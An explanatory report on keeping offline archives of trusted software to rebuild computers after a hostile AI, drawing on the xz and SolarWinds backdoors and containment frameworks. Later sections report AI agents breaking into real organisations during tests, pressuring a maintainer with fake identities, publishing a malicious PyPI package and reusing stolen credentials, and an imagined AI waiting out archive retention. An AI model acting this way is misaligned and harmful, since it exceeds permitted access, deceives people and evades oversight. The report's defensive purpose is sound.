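# Offline archives of known-good software and hardware for rebuilding after a hostile AI

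## Why a rebuild would need copies made beforehand

An offline archive of known-good software and hardware is a store of programs, documents and machines kept disconnected from every network, so that people can build trustworthy computers again after an intruder has altered the ones in daily use. Companies and governments already keep smaller stores to protect against fires, failed disks and criminals. In this report the intruder is a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the people trying to control it and can break into and alter computers. No such system has had free access to the world's computers, and few people have written about how to recover from one that did. Most of the useful evidence comes from ordinary break-ins, the preservation of digital records and recent incidents with AI systems.

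The tools used to check and repair a compromised computer may be compromised too. Suppose a technician suspects that someone has broken into an office computer and runs a virus scanner on it. The scanner gets its list of files from the operating system, which the intruder may have changed to hide certain files. Reinstalling the operating system helps only if the installer is clean, and the technician probably downloaded the installer on the same computer. A colleague's computer might also be compromised. *Disaster Recovery*, a page from the wiki of the privacy-focused operating system Whonix, ranks recovery methods by security. It places work on a compromised machine that is running and connected to the internet last, work on a running machine that is offline higher, and work on a machine that is switched off higher still.

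If the intruder may have altered any connected machine, the technician cannot be sure of getting a clean computer by borrowing another connected one, which may have been altered too. The technician needs something the intruder never touched. It has to date from before the break-in, because a copy made afterward may contain the same alterations. People could in principle write new software from scratch on an old computer that was never online, but they would still need to have kept that computer.

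### Basic terms

Programmers write *source code*, text that people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the form that the machine runs. An expert can, with effort, check source code for hostile changes, but binaries are far harder to read, and most users receive only binaries. *Firmware* is software that runs before or beneath the operating system. It is stored in a device's own chips, so wiping the disk generally doesn't remove it. An *implant* is a hidden change to software, firmware or hardware that serves an intruder.

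An archive needs working compilers and machines to run them on, as well as source code. *finding bottom turtle*, a blog post about building the Linux operating system from source, traces the tools required back to gcc, a widely used compiler. Building gcc takes a C compiler and most of a basic Unix system, so anyone building Linux from source has to start on a running system that somebody else built. A tampered compiler could also insert a back door into a program whose source code is clean, which programmers call the Trusting Trust attack. The post describes a pragmatic camp that considers the attack very difficult to carry out because modern programs are so complex. That may well be right about human attackers, but it is much less clear whether the difficulty would stop a capable AI.

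A *backup* is a copy of data or a whole system that people keep so they can restore what they lose. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* explains how developers use hashes to track the more than 25 million lines of source code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They hash each contribution together with the hashes of earlier ones, so rewriting an old contribution changes every later hash. Experts can review the code once, and a user can confirm just before running a program that it matches what they reviewed.

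Comparing hashes is a very useful way to check that two files are the same, but it does not reveal an implant that was already in the original. An intruder who controls the computer that calculates the hashes can also make it display the expected hash for a file whose real hash is different.

A *recovery seed* is a small, protected set of software, documents and machines from which people can rebuild a larger trusted system. It can be small because people can use the first clean machines to build or check the next ones. Its contents have to be *known-good*, which means they are believed, on stated evidence, to be free of hostile changes. They may still have ordinary flaws.

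The seed also has to be stored where the intruder cannot reach it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested this on a small scale, using AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks) whose stored state had been corrupted by attacks. Both backup arrangements repaired ordinary corruption. When the attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only copies in protected storage survived, and the researchers recovered identical, working files from those copies in all eight attacks they tried. The outcome depended on whether the compromised agent could reach the copy. Each successful restore also erased the one legitimate update the researchers had made. Eight attacks on one kind of software are thin evidence about a power grid, but the mechanism is so simple that it would be surprising if it failed to carry over.

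### Three cases, by how far the intruder got

How much people need an archive depends on how much of the world is still clean.

In the one-organisation case, the intruder has altered the machines of a single company or agency, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Defenders have a good deal of experience with break-ins of this size. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists the options for a machine that has been drawn into a criminal network. They range from cutting the connection and killing the malicious process to wiping the disk, reinstalling from known-good media, replacing every password and key, and checking the neighbouring machines. The thorough option works because the rest of the world can supply the known-good media. The organisation's own data and settings have to come from its backups, which fail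 more often than people expect. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of how manufacturers recover from ransomware (malicious software that locks up a victim's data for payment), describes "backup over-trust", in which responders assume without checking that the newest backup is clean and complete. The attackers may have corrupted the backup or planted something in it before anyone noticed them. Restoring a contaminated login system or engineering workstation then lets them back in.

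In the one-country case, the intruder is in a country's government, telephone and power networks, while suppliers abroad are still clean. Foreign vendors could send fresh copies of common software if somebody could carry them in and people trusted the sender. But nobody abroad would have the control settings of a particular water plant. Quantity would also be a problem, because thousands of organisations would want clean machines and skilled people in the same week.

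In the worldwide case, most connected machines are suspect, including vendors' download servers, cloud backups and the computers on which programmers write repairs. There is no unaffected outside group to ask for help. People can start only from what they stored offline beforehand and the few machines that escaped by luck. An archive matters most in this case, which nobody has experienced.

A compromise of one organisation can quickly become worldwide. An intruder inside a software company could use its updates to reach customers everywhere, and the people responding may not know for some time how far the compromise has spread.

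### What officials asked for in RAND's exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, provides some evidence that decision-makers would turn to such copies. Its report *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour discussion, with no preparation needed, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future.

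In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second turn, set a week later, reveals that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

The groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 members. Of the 50 people, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only one person in the third group had a government background, while everyone in the fourth did.

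In the second turn of all four runs, participants judged that critical infrastructure was probably so badly compromised that it might not be easy to recover. They wanted to be able to reset it to backups. Smith and colleagues give finance, food and health care as examples of such infrastructure. Participants in one run added that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so they would need a trusted way to talk to each other. Many doubted that anyone could respond effectively by that stage, so they strongly emphasized preparing in advance.

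A group of officials and a group of junior analysts both wanted backups, which carries some weight. But in the scenario the AI was everywhere, so it is hard to see what else they would have asked for. The exercise did not test whether any backup would work, and it is not clear what participants meant by "backup". The report's wording could refer to a standby control system that stays connected, which would be as exposed as the main one, or to a stored copy on a disconnected disk, which would not be.

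### Why stopping the AI comes before rebuilding

The fullest account of where rebuilding fits into a response is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University. It deals with incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, no recovery plan helps, and only earlier work to prevent incidents from reaching that point is useful. An archive is therefore useful only when regaining control is extremely costly but possible.

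He sets out three stages for responding to those incidents. *Containment* takes away the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electrical power that the AI runs on. The measures range from isolating a single facility to shutting down power across whole regions, which he expects would harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. Containment can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it cannot act freely. *Threat neutralization* then eliminates the AI. *Recovery* repairs the damage, including any caused by the shutdown.

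Neutralization comes before recovery because a contained AI is likely to start up again by default once the power and networks return, and it may have left dormant copies of itself to make sure of that. He writes that lifting containment too early "resets the clock", but also that recovery can begin with containment alone, only with more pain and worse odds. He says that replacing all the network and computing equipment would almost certainly neutralize the threat, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence.

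That option depends on having clean equipment and clean software to put on it. Gruetzemacher lists governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as the things to restore first, but does not say what people would restore them from. His closest suggestion is that data centres might have a "safe mode" to start up in after an incident, while engineers check that the threat is gone.

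The last part of the framework, *resilience*, is preparation before any incident. Some of this preparation keeps it possible to regain control, for instance by giving power plants a physical off-switch that no software can override. The rest makes a shutdown survivable, and his priorities there are food, medicines and power. A store of clean software would fit beside them. If people could rebuild faster, a shutdown would do less harm, and by his argument leaders would be more willing to order one in time.

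All this assumes that people can still beat the AI. Gruetzemacher relies on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, in which the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent system has to obey the limits of computation and physics, so engineers can build defences on those limits. The forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* is more pessimistic about how hard that would be, but grants that success would also protect against people who misuse an obedient AI. The case for an archive rests on incidents in which people regain control and then find that they cannot trust their machines, so a reader who thinks a hostile AI would simply win has little reason to build one.

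The framework is also a useful check on the three cases, because it makes nearly the same division. For accidents, as opposed to deliberate attacks by an AI, Gruetzemacher plans automatic cut-offs at organisational, national and global levels. His severity classes are separate from this division and rank incidents by how drastic a shutdown they justify.

### No costed plan found

A search of AI-safety forums, policy institutes and research preprints, repeated in October 2026, found no published plan for an archive of this kind that included costs. The search did not cover government continuity plans, so such a plan may exist out of public view.

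Most published work is about detecting an incident and stopping it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) groups its recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, with no heading for recovery. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) covers a product that blocks the credentials a runaway agent needs, and a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that will not run without valid authorization. Even a perfect off-switch would not repair the machines that had already been altered. The capacity to stop an incident may also be less ready than it looks. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) includes the heading "Response capacity exists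 on paper only".

The closest proposal on the forums is *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, by a pseudonymous funder, A_donor, who offers advice and some seed money to anyone willing to lead the project. The project would archive AI safety research and set up refuges where people could continue it, growing their own food if necessary. An archive for rebuilding would instead hold clean operating systems and spare computers. *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls for "human backups" at every level from the individual to the country. The archive would need these too, because someone has to know how to start the machines.

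## What "known-good" means

People who call a copy of some software known-good may mean that the copy is *faithful*, that the release was *clean*, or that the software is *sound*. A copy is faithful if it is identical to what the software's makers released. A release is clean if nobody put a hostile change into it before it went out. Soundness is the most demanding claim, because it means the software has no flaw an attacker could exploit. A faithful copy may still contain a hostile change, and clean software very often has exploitable flaws.

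A matching hash is evidence only that a copy is faithful, and only if the reference hash came from a trustworthy source. Many makers also publish a *digital signature*, a code computed from the file with a secret key that only they should hold. An intruder who swaps the file cannot produce a valid signature for the new one without that key. But if the makers sign a release that contains an implant, the signature will still be valid.

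These checks stop some real attacks. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes how intruders broke into the servers that distributed the file-transfer program vsFTPd and replaced the official release. Anyone who typed ":)" as a username on the altered version got full control of the machine. A hash recorded before the swap would have exposed it. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* describes a similar attack, in which someone used a stolen access token to put altered copies of the security scanner Trivy under trusted version labels. In the two cases below, however, the copies were faithful and still contained a backdoor.

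### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public emails and code changes how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of his role. Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021 and then kept sending useful ones. In 2022 several other people, probably invented for the purpose, complained that the project was slow and pressed Collin to share control. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first official release, version 5.4.2.

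Tan put the two parts of the backdoor in different places. On 23 February 2024 Tan added test files to the project's public code repository, with the backdoor's machine code hidden inside them. Developers test compression programs on odd and damaged files, so nobody looked at these closely. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as a *tarball*, the bundle of source code from which Linux distributors build their packages. The tarball contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a distributor built a Debian or Red Hat style package for ordinary PC processors, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the finished library. Tan released version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor, on 9 March.

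On affected systems, the backdoor let Tan run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login, without logging in. Comparing the tarball with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release tarballs normally contain several build scripts that the repository lacks, so its presence alone was not suspicious.

Andres Freund, a developer who stressed that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because it was slow. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that SSH logins on his Debian test system were using too much processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting errors in the xz library. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He published his warning on 29 March, five weeks after the release of 5.6.0. If Tan had written faster code, the backdoor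 might well have reached the stable editions of the big Linux distributions.

The distributors had faithful copies of a compromised release. Checking signatures didn't help, because Tan was an official maintainer and signed the tarballs. Persson wrote on a mailing list for the Linux distribution Fedora that Fedora had held Tan's public key since May 2023, and that the same key had apparently signed both older and newer tarballs.

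Whether an archive made on 15 March 2024 would have stored the backdoor depends on what the archivists copied. The newest tarball contained a working backdoor. The repository contained the hidden code but not the script that activates it. Collin, posting as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, calls the files holding that code harmless without the script and decided to leave them in the project's history. The stable edition of Debian contained neither part, because distributors had mostly put the new versions into pre-release editions. On 30 March, Debian shut down package building and rebuilt its build machines from the stable edition.

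An archive of the repository made on 15 February is harder to judge, because published accounts of even this closely studied backdoor differ by a month on when the tampering started. The timeline dates the arrival of the hidden files to 23 February, but *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first backdoor commit (a recorded change to the code) to 22 January.

At least one real archive, Docker Hub, stored the backdoor. Docker Hub is a public library of *images*, which are ready-made copies of configured systems. In August 2025, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that images there still contained the backdoor more than a year after its discovery. Haruyama (2025) asked Debian to remove ten of its official images, some dated 11 March 2024, and listed them by hash, which identifies each infected image exactly. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially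 malicious images* counted at least 35 affected images and reported that Debian was keeping its own as "historical artifacts".

### The SolarWinds compromise

SolarWinds sells Orion, a network-monitoring program. The intruders in this case had got into the computers that turned Orion's source code into the finished product, so they did not need a maintainer's trust. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the October 2019 release contained changes that seem to have been a test of whether the intruders could insert code. A tool for inserting the real backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST, followed in February 2020.

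CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how that tool worked. Every second, it checked whether the build server had started compiling software. If the software was Orion, it compared the hash of one source file with an expected value, because replacing the wrong version could have caused an error that alerted the developers. It then replaced the file with a version containing SUNBURST, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. A programmer who read the source code before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds later confirmed that the intruders had never modified its source code repository.

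The company then signed the result. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the security firm's public disclosure of the attack, dates the signature on one backdoored file to 24 March 2020. The intruders removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems that June, and the company did not learn of the attack until 12 December. The table combines release dates from KPMG (2020) with an advisory from SolarWinds (2021). SUPERNOVA, in the last column, was separate malware that attackers installed through an ordinary flaw in Orion.

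| Orion version | Release date | Contains SUNBURST | Open to SUPERNOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019.4 | October 2019 | No, but contains test changes | Yes |
| 2019.4 Hotfix 5 | 26 March 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| 2020.2 | 4 June 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| 2020.2 Hotfix 1 | 24 June 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| 2020.2.1 | 25 August 2020 | No | Yes |
| 2020.2.4 | 25 January 2021 | No | No |

As with xz, customers had exact copies of a compromised release. SolarWinds had used the same certificate to sign Hotfix 4, which did not contain SUNBURST, and Hotfix 5, which did. An archive that saved the newest version of Orion on any day from 26 March to 24 August 2020 would have stored the implant, even in the two months after the intruders had cleaned up and left.

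Going back to an earlier version would have removed SUNBURST but not the flaw behind SUPERNOVA, which was in every older release. Even 2020.2.4, which fixed both problems, had other vulnerabilities that SolarWinds advised customers to fix by upgrading again. So whoever picks a version to archive may have to choose between a possible implant and a known flaw.

Testing the archived copy might not have helped either. FireEye found that SUNBURST stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and looked for security tools before doing anything. It also needed instructions from outside. SolarWinds estimates that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version and that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. It also says that servers without internet access could not have been affected. This is somewhat reassuring for people restoring software on a disconnected machine, but an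 implant built by a hostile AI might contain all the instructions it needs.

In both cases, people who had archived the source repository and built the program on clean machines would have avoided a working backdoor. But source repositories can be compromised too. Kokkonis and colleagues describe the 2021 attack on PHP, a programming language used for websites, in which intruders put a backdoor directly into the repository, though somebody noticed it before the next official release. Archiving source code was also not an option for Orion's customers, who had none. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a meeting on software security in government said buyers of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software can trust the code and the process that delivers it.

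### A perfect vault, sealed a day late

An archive could be kept in a vault that no intruder can enter and where no disk decays, and still preserve compromised software. Suppose its custodians fill it on 25 February 2024 and record a hash for every file. They include xz 5.6.0, which was released the day before with a backdoor. Each year they recompute the hashes on a trustworthy computer, and all of them match. After ten years they still have an exact copy of the backdoor. A disc from 2020 left in a desk drawer would be a better source of xz because it predates the backdoor.

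More guards or better disks would not fix this, because the fault was there before the vault closed. A rule against changing the contents can even make things worse, because it also stops the custodians from replacing a bad file. They would need a separate catalogue they could still amend, so that when somebody publishes the hash of a backdoored file, they can look it up and mark their copy. They should probably not destroy the copy, because investigators need samples. The day after Freund's warning, Fernhout (2024) noted that GitHub seemed to have taken down the xz repositories but that archive.org still had the malicious tarballs.

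### The standard an archive can meet

Reviewers cannot realistically prove that a whole operating system is clean. They have too much code to read, and they may not recognise hostile code when they see it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that participants in an industry meeting said it is hard to tell a malicious change from an honest bug. For example, a small typing error that Tan introduced in February 2024 switched off one of xz's security features.

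Automated checks can help find backdoors by comparing a new version of a program with an older one. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily that runs the new version on many automatically generated inputs and flags behaviour that is both unusual and absent from the old version. It caught 90% of backdoors in individual changes and 83% in full releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. By design, it cannot find a backdoor that was already in the old version. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had language models compare compiled copies of xz 5.6.0 and 5.4.7. GPT-5 classified the changes as malicious, while the smaller GPT-5 mini classified its own summary of them as benign. The backdoor in 5.6.0 was already famous, so this is weak evidence about unknown ones. Both methods need an older copy, which is a good reason for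 an archive to keep several versions of each program.

An archive can offer a record for each item, giving its date, its origin and the checks people have made on it. The entry for a copy of xz might list who released it and when, where the custodians got it, which other copies it matches and whether anyone has reviewed the code. Some suppliers already provide part of this. Docker describes signed records for one of its product lines that show who built an image, when and from what source. Such a record would not have revealed SUNBURST, since it would have listed SolarWinds' own build server as the origin. But once people learned that the server had been compromised, they could have used the records to find every copy that came from it.

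"Known-good", then, basically means no more than "not yet known bad", and people dealing with real incidents talk this way. SolarWinds titled its list of unaffected products "not known to be affected". Within half an hour of Freund's warning, Gaynor (2024) asked whether releases before 5.6.0 were the only ones known to be unaffected. Liguori (2024) answered that even the older tarballs on the project's website were suspect, because the attacker had the signing key and could have altered them. Debian went back to version 5.4.5, which Tan had also released.

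Still, an early date and an independent origin each rule out particular kinds of tampering. The Python programming language included its own copy of xz 5.2.5. *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor* points out that this version came out before Tan had contributed anything, so it cannot contain Tan's work. The Python developers also kept their own copy of the source, so an intruder on the xz website could not have altered it afterwards. Collin later wrote that Tan had never had access to the main website. Liguori's worry therefore seems to have been unfounded. Nobody reading the warning that day could have known this, but the Python developers didn't need to know it to rule out tampering through the website. Their copy could still contain a change by an earlier, undetected intruder.

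Comparing copies of software can reveal tampering only if their origins are independent at the step where the tampering could happen. If Debian and Fedora had compared hashes of xz 5.6.0, the hashes would have matched, because both distributions got the tarball from Tan. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different login credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to compromise all three in the same way to avoid detection. The comparison would still miss a hostile change in the source code that all three share.

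Age is especially valuable in an archive meant for use against a hostile AI. A copy that dates from before any AI could have planted an implant, and that has not been altered since, cannot contain an AI implant. But it will also have every flaw that people have since found and fixed, and a hostile AI would probably be very good at exploiting those.

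## Choosing the date of a copy

A newer copy has fewer known flaws, but a hostile AI may already have altered it. The best copy would be one made the day before the AI's first hostile change, since it would have the most patches of any clean copy. The *cut-off date* is the latest copy date that people can assume is earlier than any hostile change. Nobody will know this date in advance, and people may get it wrong even afterwards.

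In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had to move a date like this earlier. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests that should have had no internet access. The company had searched the records of 141,006 test runs, and the earliest break-ins it found were from April. In a reassessment that September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A cut-off at the end of March, based on the July report, would have been at least two months too late.

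Anthropic had written records of everything its models did, but most victims have far fewer records. The two organisations it had managed to reach by July had not noticed the break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on break-ins the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025, warns that the usual 90 days of activity logs are too few to reveal how intruders who stay for a long time got in. Some intruders also wipe the logs.

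### A worked example

*Dwell time* is the time between an intruder's first hostile change and its discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that dwell time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months. This assumes that an undiscovered intruder has the same chance of being found each month, however long it has been there. The chance that the dwell time is longer than *a* months is then e^(−a/12).

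A copy that is *a* months old on the day of discovery is clean if it predates the first change, which means the dwell time is shorter than *a*. With a mean dwell time of 12 months, the chance of this is 1 − e^(−a/12). For a 12-month-old copy, that is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. The table also gives results for a mean of 24 months and for an intruder that stays inactive for three years, after which discovery takes another 12 months on average.

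| Age of copy at discovery | Clean, if mean dwell time is 12 months | Clean, if mean is 24 months | Clean, if the intruder first lies low for 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 12% | 0% |
| 12 months | 63% | 39% | 0% |
| 24 months | 86% | 63% | 0% |
| 36 months | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| 60 months | 99% | 92% | 86% |
| 120 months | over 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% |

A mean of 12 months is pessimistic for ordinary crime. Mandiant found a median dwell time of 14 days across all its 2025 cases, which include ransomware gangs that announce themselves. The median was 122 days for espionage, and cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, averaged 393 days. If dwell times in each group were exponentially distributed, a three-month-old copy would be clean in about 99% of all cases, 40% of espionage cases and 21% of BRICKSTORM cases. A hostile AI preparing to take over would presumably behave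 more like a spy than a ransomware gang, so 12 months is a reasonable starting point. But Mandiant can only measure intrusions that somebody found, so the real average for careful intruders may be much longer.

### Why keep copies of several ages

Suppose the custodians hold four copies, which are 3, 12, 24 and 60 months old when someone discovers the intruder. If one of them predates the first hostile change, so do all the older ones. The chance of having any clean copy is therefore the chance that the 60-month copy is clean, which is 99%. The newer copies only reduce how far back people have to go to find a clean one.

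With a 12-month mean, the newest clean copy would be the 3-month one in 22% of cases, the 12-month one in 41%, the 24-month one in 23% and the 60-month one in 13%. On average, people would restore a copy about 19 months old. If they kept only the oldest copy, they would have the same 99% chance of a clean copy but would lose five years every time they restored it.

That average applies only if people can tell which copies are clean. If they can't, they may have to fall back on the oldest one anyway, so working out when the intrusion began matters about as much as having the copies. A staggered set helps with this too, because investigators who find an implant can check the older copies to see when it first appears. This gives only the latest possible start date, since the intruder may have made an earlier change that nobody has recognised.

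Custodians can also choose the ages without relying on the exponential formula, by making each copy twice as old as the next newer one, for instance 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 months. If the first hostile change happened between 3 and 96 months ago, the newest clean copy is at most about twice as old as the change. Because copies keep getting older, custodians would have to make a new one every three months. If they kept them all, they would have 32 after eight years, which is a lot of disks but a reasonable number for a recovery seed.

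### What an extra year costs

Under the 12-month assumption, the chance that a copy is clean is zero for a new copy and 63% for a year-old one. A second year of age adds 23 percentage points, a third 9, a fourth 3 and a fifth about 1. But every extra year also means losing roughly another year of records and patches, and makes it more likely that the software won't run on current machines.

A hospital that restores a two-year-old copy of its records loses two years of patient histories, but restoring a compiler of the same age loses none. It therefore makes sense to store programs and records separately, and to combine old programs with the newest records that people are willing to trust. Records are safer than programs because the computer does not normally run them, but an intruder can build a file that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, and an old program has more of those flaws.

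### Old flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found

How many flaws an old program may hide became much clearer in April 2026, when Anthropic published an account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. They describe three in detail:

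- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely.
- A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that ran a common file-sharing service.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that most large video services rely on, let a specially made video file crash the program. The underlying mistake dated from 2003.

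A 2025 copy of OpenBSD would have been no safer from the first of these flaws than a 2015 copy, because both contained it. Until someone finds a flaw and fixes it, a newer copy offers no more protection against it. When Carlini and colleagues published, programmers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so even the newest software contained nearly all of them. Mandiant also estimates, in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), that attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, a week before the patch comes out, so even a fully updated copy can contain flaws that attackers are already using.

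A sealed copy becomes easier to attack once patches for its software are released, because each patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as potentially usable and produced a working attack in more than half of its attempts on those. An archive sealed in 2023 would probably contain many of the same flaws. Custodians therefore have a strong reason to want a copy made after the many repairs that Mythos Preview prompted, but by then capable AI systems could have tampered with the software.

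These results come from Anthropic, which makes the model, and outsiders could not check most of them at the time because the details were still secret. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack because Linux has several layers of defence. Old software is safer still on a disconnected machine, because an attacker needs a network to reach the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, and people can patch the machine before reconnecting it.

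A partial solution is to keep an old copy of the source code and store later security fixes beside it as separate, dated changes. A reviewer can read a ten-line fix much more carefully than a whole new release. But Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, so reviewers would have thousands of fixes to read, and a harmful change can be as small as the typing error that Jia Tan put into xz. Custodians would probably have to start with the programs an attacker can reach first, such as those that handle network traffic.

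### How a patient intruder defeats the schedule

The exponential formula assumes the same chance of discovery every month. That assumption fails if the intruder chooses when to become visible. In the last column of the table, the AI makes its changes and then does nothing noticeable for three years. The 24-month copy, which seemed to have an 86% chance of being safe, is certain to contain the changes. The 60-month copy's chance of being safe falls from 99% to 86%.

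An AI that knew the custodians destroyed every copy after five years could wait them out. The custodians should therefore keep at least one very old copy permanently, even though the formula makes it look like poor value. While the AI waited, its developers might replace it, an update might overwrite its changes, or somebody might find them by accident, as Freund found the xz backdoor. These risks probably limit how long an AI would want to wait, but nobody has a good basis for saying whether the limit is one year or ten.

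The percentages can also mislead if the compromise is worldwide. When intrusions are unrelated, a 22% chance that a three-month-old copy is clean means about one victim in five has a usable copy and may be able to help the others. But if a single AI altered everyone's software through the same update, the three-month-old copies of that software are probably all clean or all compromised. Many organisations keeping copies of the same age would then provide little more protection than one organisation doing so.

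### Tampering by AI agents in 2026

In two incidents, AI agents tried to put malicious code into software that other people use. The agents were trying to complete security exercises that people had given them, and neither incident involved a plan to take over computers.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how an AI agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, and this was the most serious case. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

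This is uncomfortably similar to the xz case, where invented people also pressed Collin. But Jia Tan spent more than two years on xz, while all the unsanctioned activity AISI found took place within four days. An AI could also work on many projects at once. AISI stresses that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and that faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible. It can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on someone being alert.

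The attempt that succeeded was one of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. During a test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

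Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on operational mistakes, because the models had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation. It now says that Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet and was reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond the exercise.

An archivist who copied PyPI during that hour would have stored the malicious package, and could have avoided it by copying the next day. People took five weeks to discover the xz backdoor and more than eight months to discover SUNBURST, so a rule against relying on releases less than a year old would have kept out all three. Custodians can still copy each release on the day it comes out, label it as untried, and change the label after a year if nobody has found anything wrong. The rule works only for tampering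 that people eventually discover, and we can infer little from three discovered cases about how long undiscovered tampering lasts.

### Is 2022 the right cut-off?

Some writers compare data from before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to *low-background steel*, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Fallout from later tests contaminated the air used in steelmaking and left traces of radioactivity in the metal, so builders of sensitive radiation detectors salvaged older steel, often from sunken ships. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits John Graham-Cumming, then technology chief of the internet company Cloudflare, with exploring the comparison, and applies it to the value of text and media that people made before AI. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* calls 2022 the digital world's 1945.

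A reliable date can rule out one kind of contamination in steel without anyone examining it, as it did for Python's old copy of xz. Otherwise, steel is a poor guide to software. A physicist can measure the radioactivity in a piece of steel, but no instrument can detect every kind of implant. Old programs also become easier to attack as people learn about their flaws, whereas old steel works as well as ever. The steel problem has largely gone away because, according to Lab News, modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal, but backdoors don't fade with time, as the infected images on Docker Hub showed.

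The year 2022 is also probably too early. AI-written text began to spread widely then, but a model that can write an essay cannot necessarily tamper with an operating system. Carlini and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.6, the model they compared with Mythos Preview, had a near-zero success rate at developing attacks on its own. That suggests a cut-off closer to the end of 2025, which would keep about three more years of patches. However, an early version of Opus 4.6 was behind the January break-in, so an AI can get into real systems without being good at writing sophisticated attacks. Companies also test models before the public hears of them.

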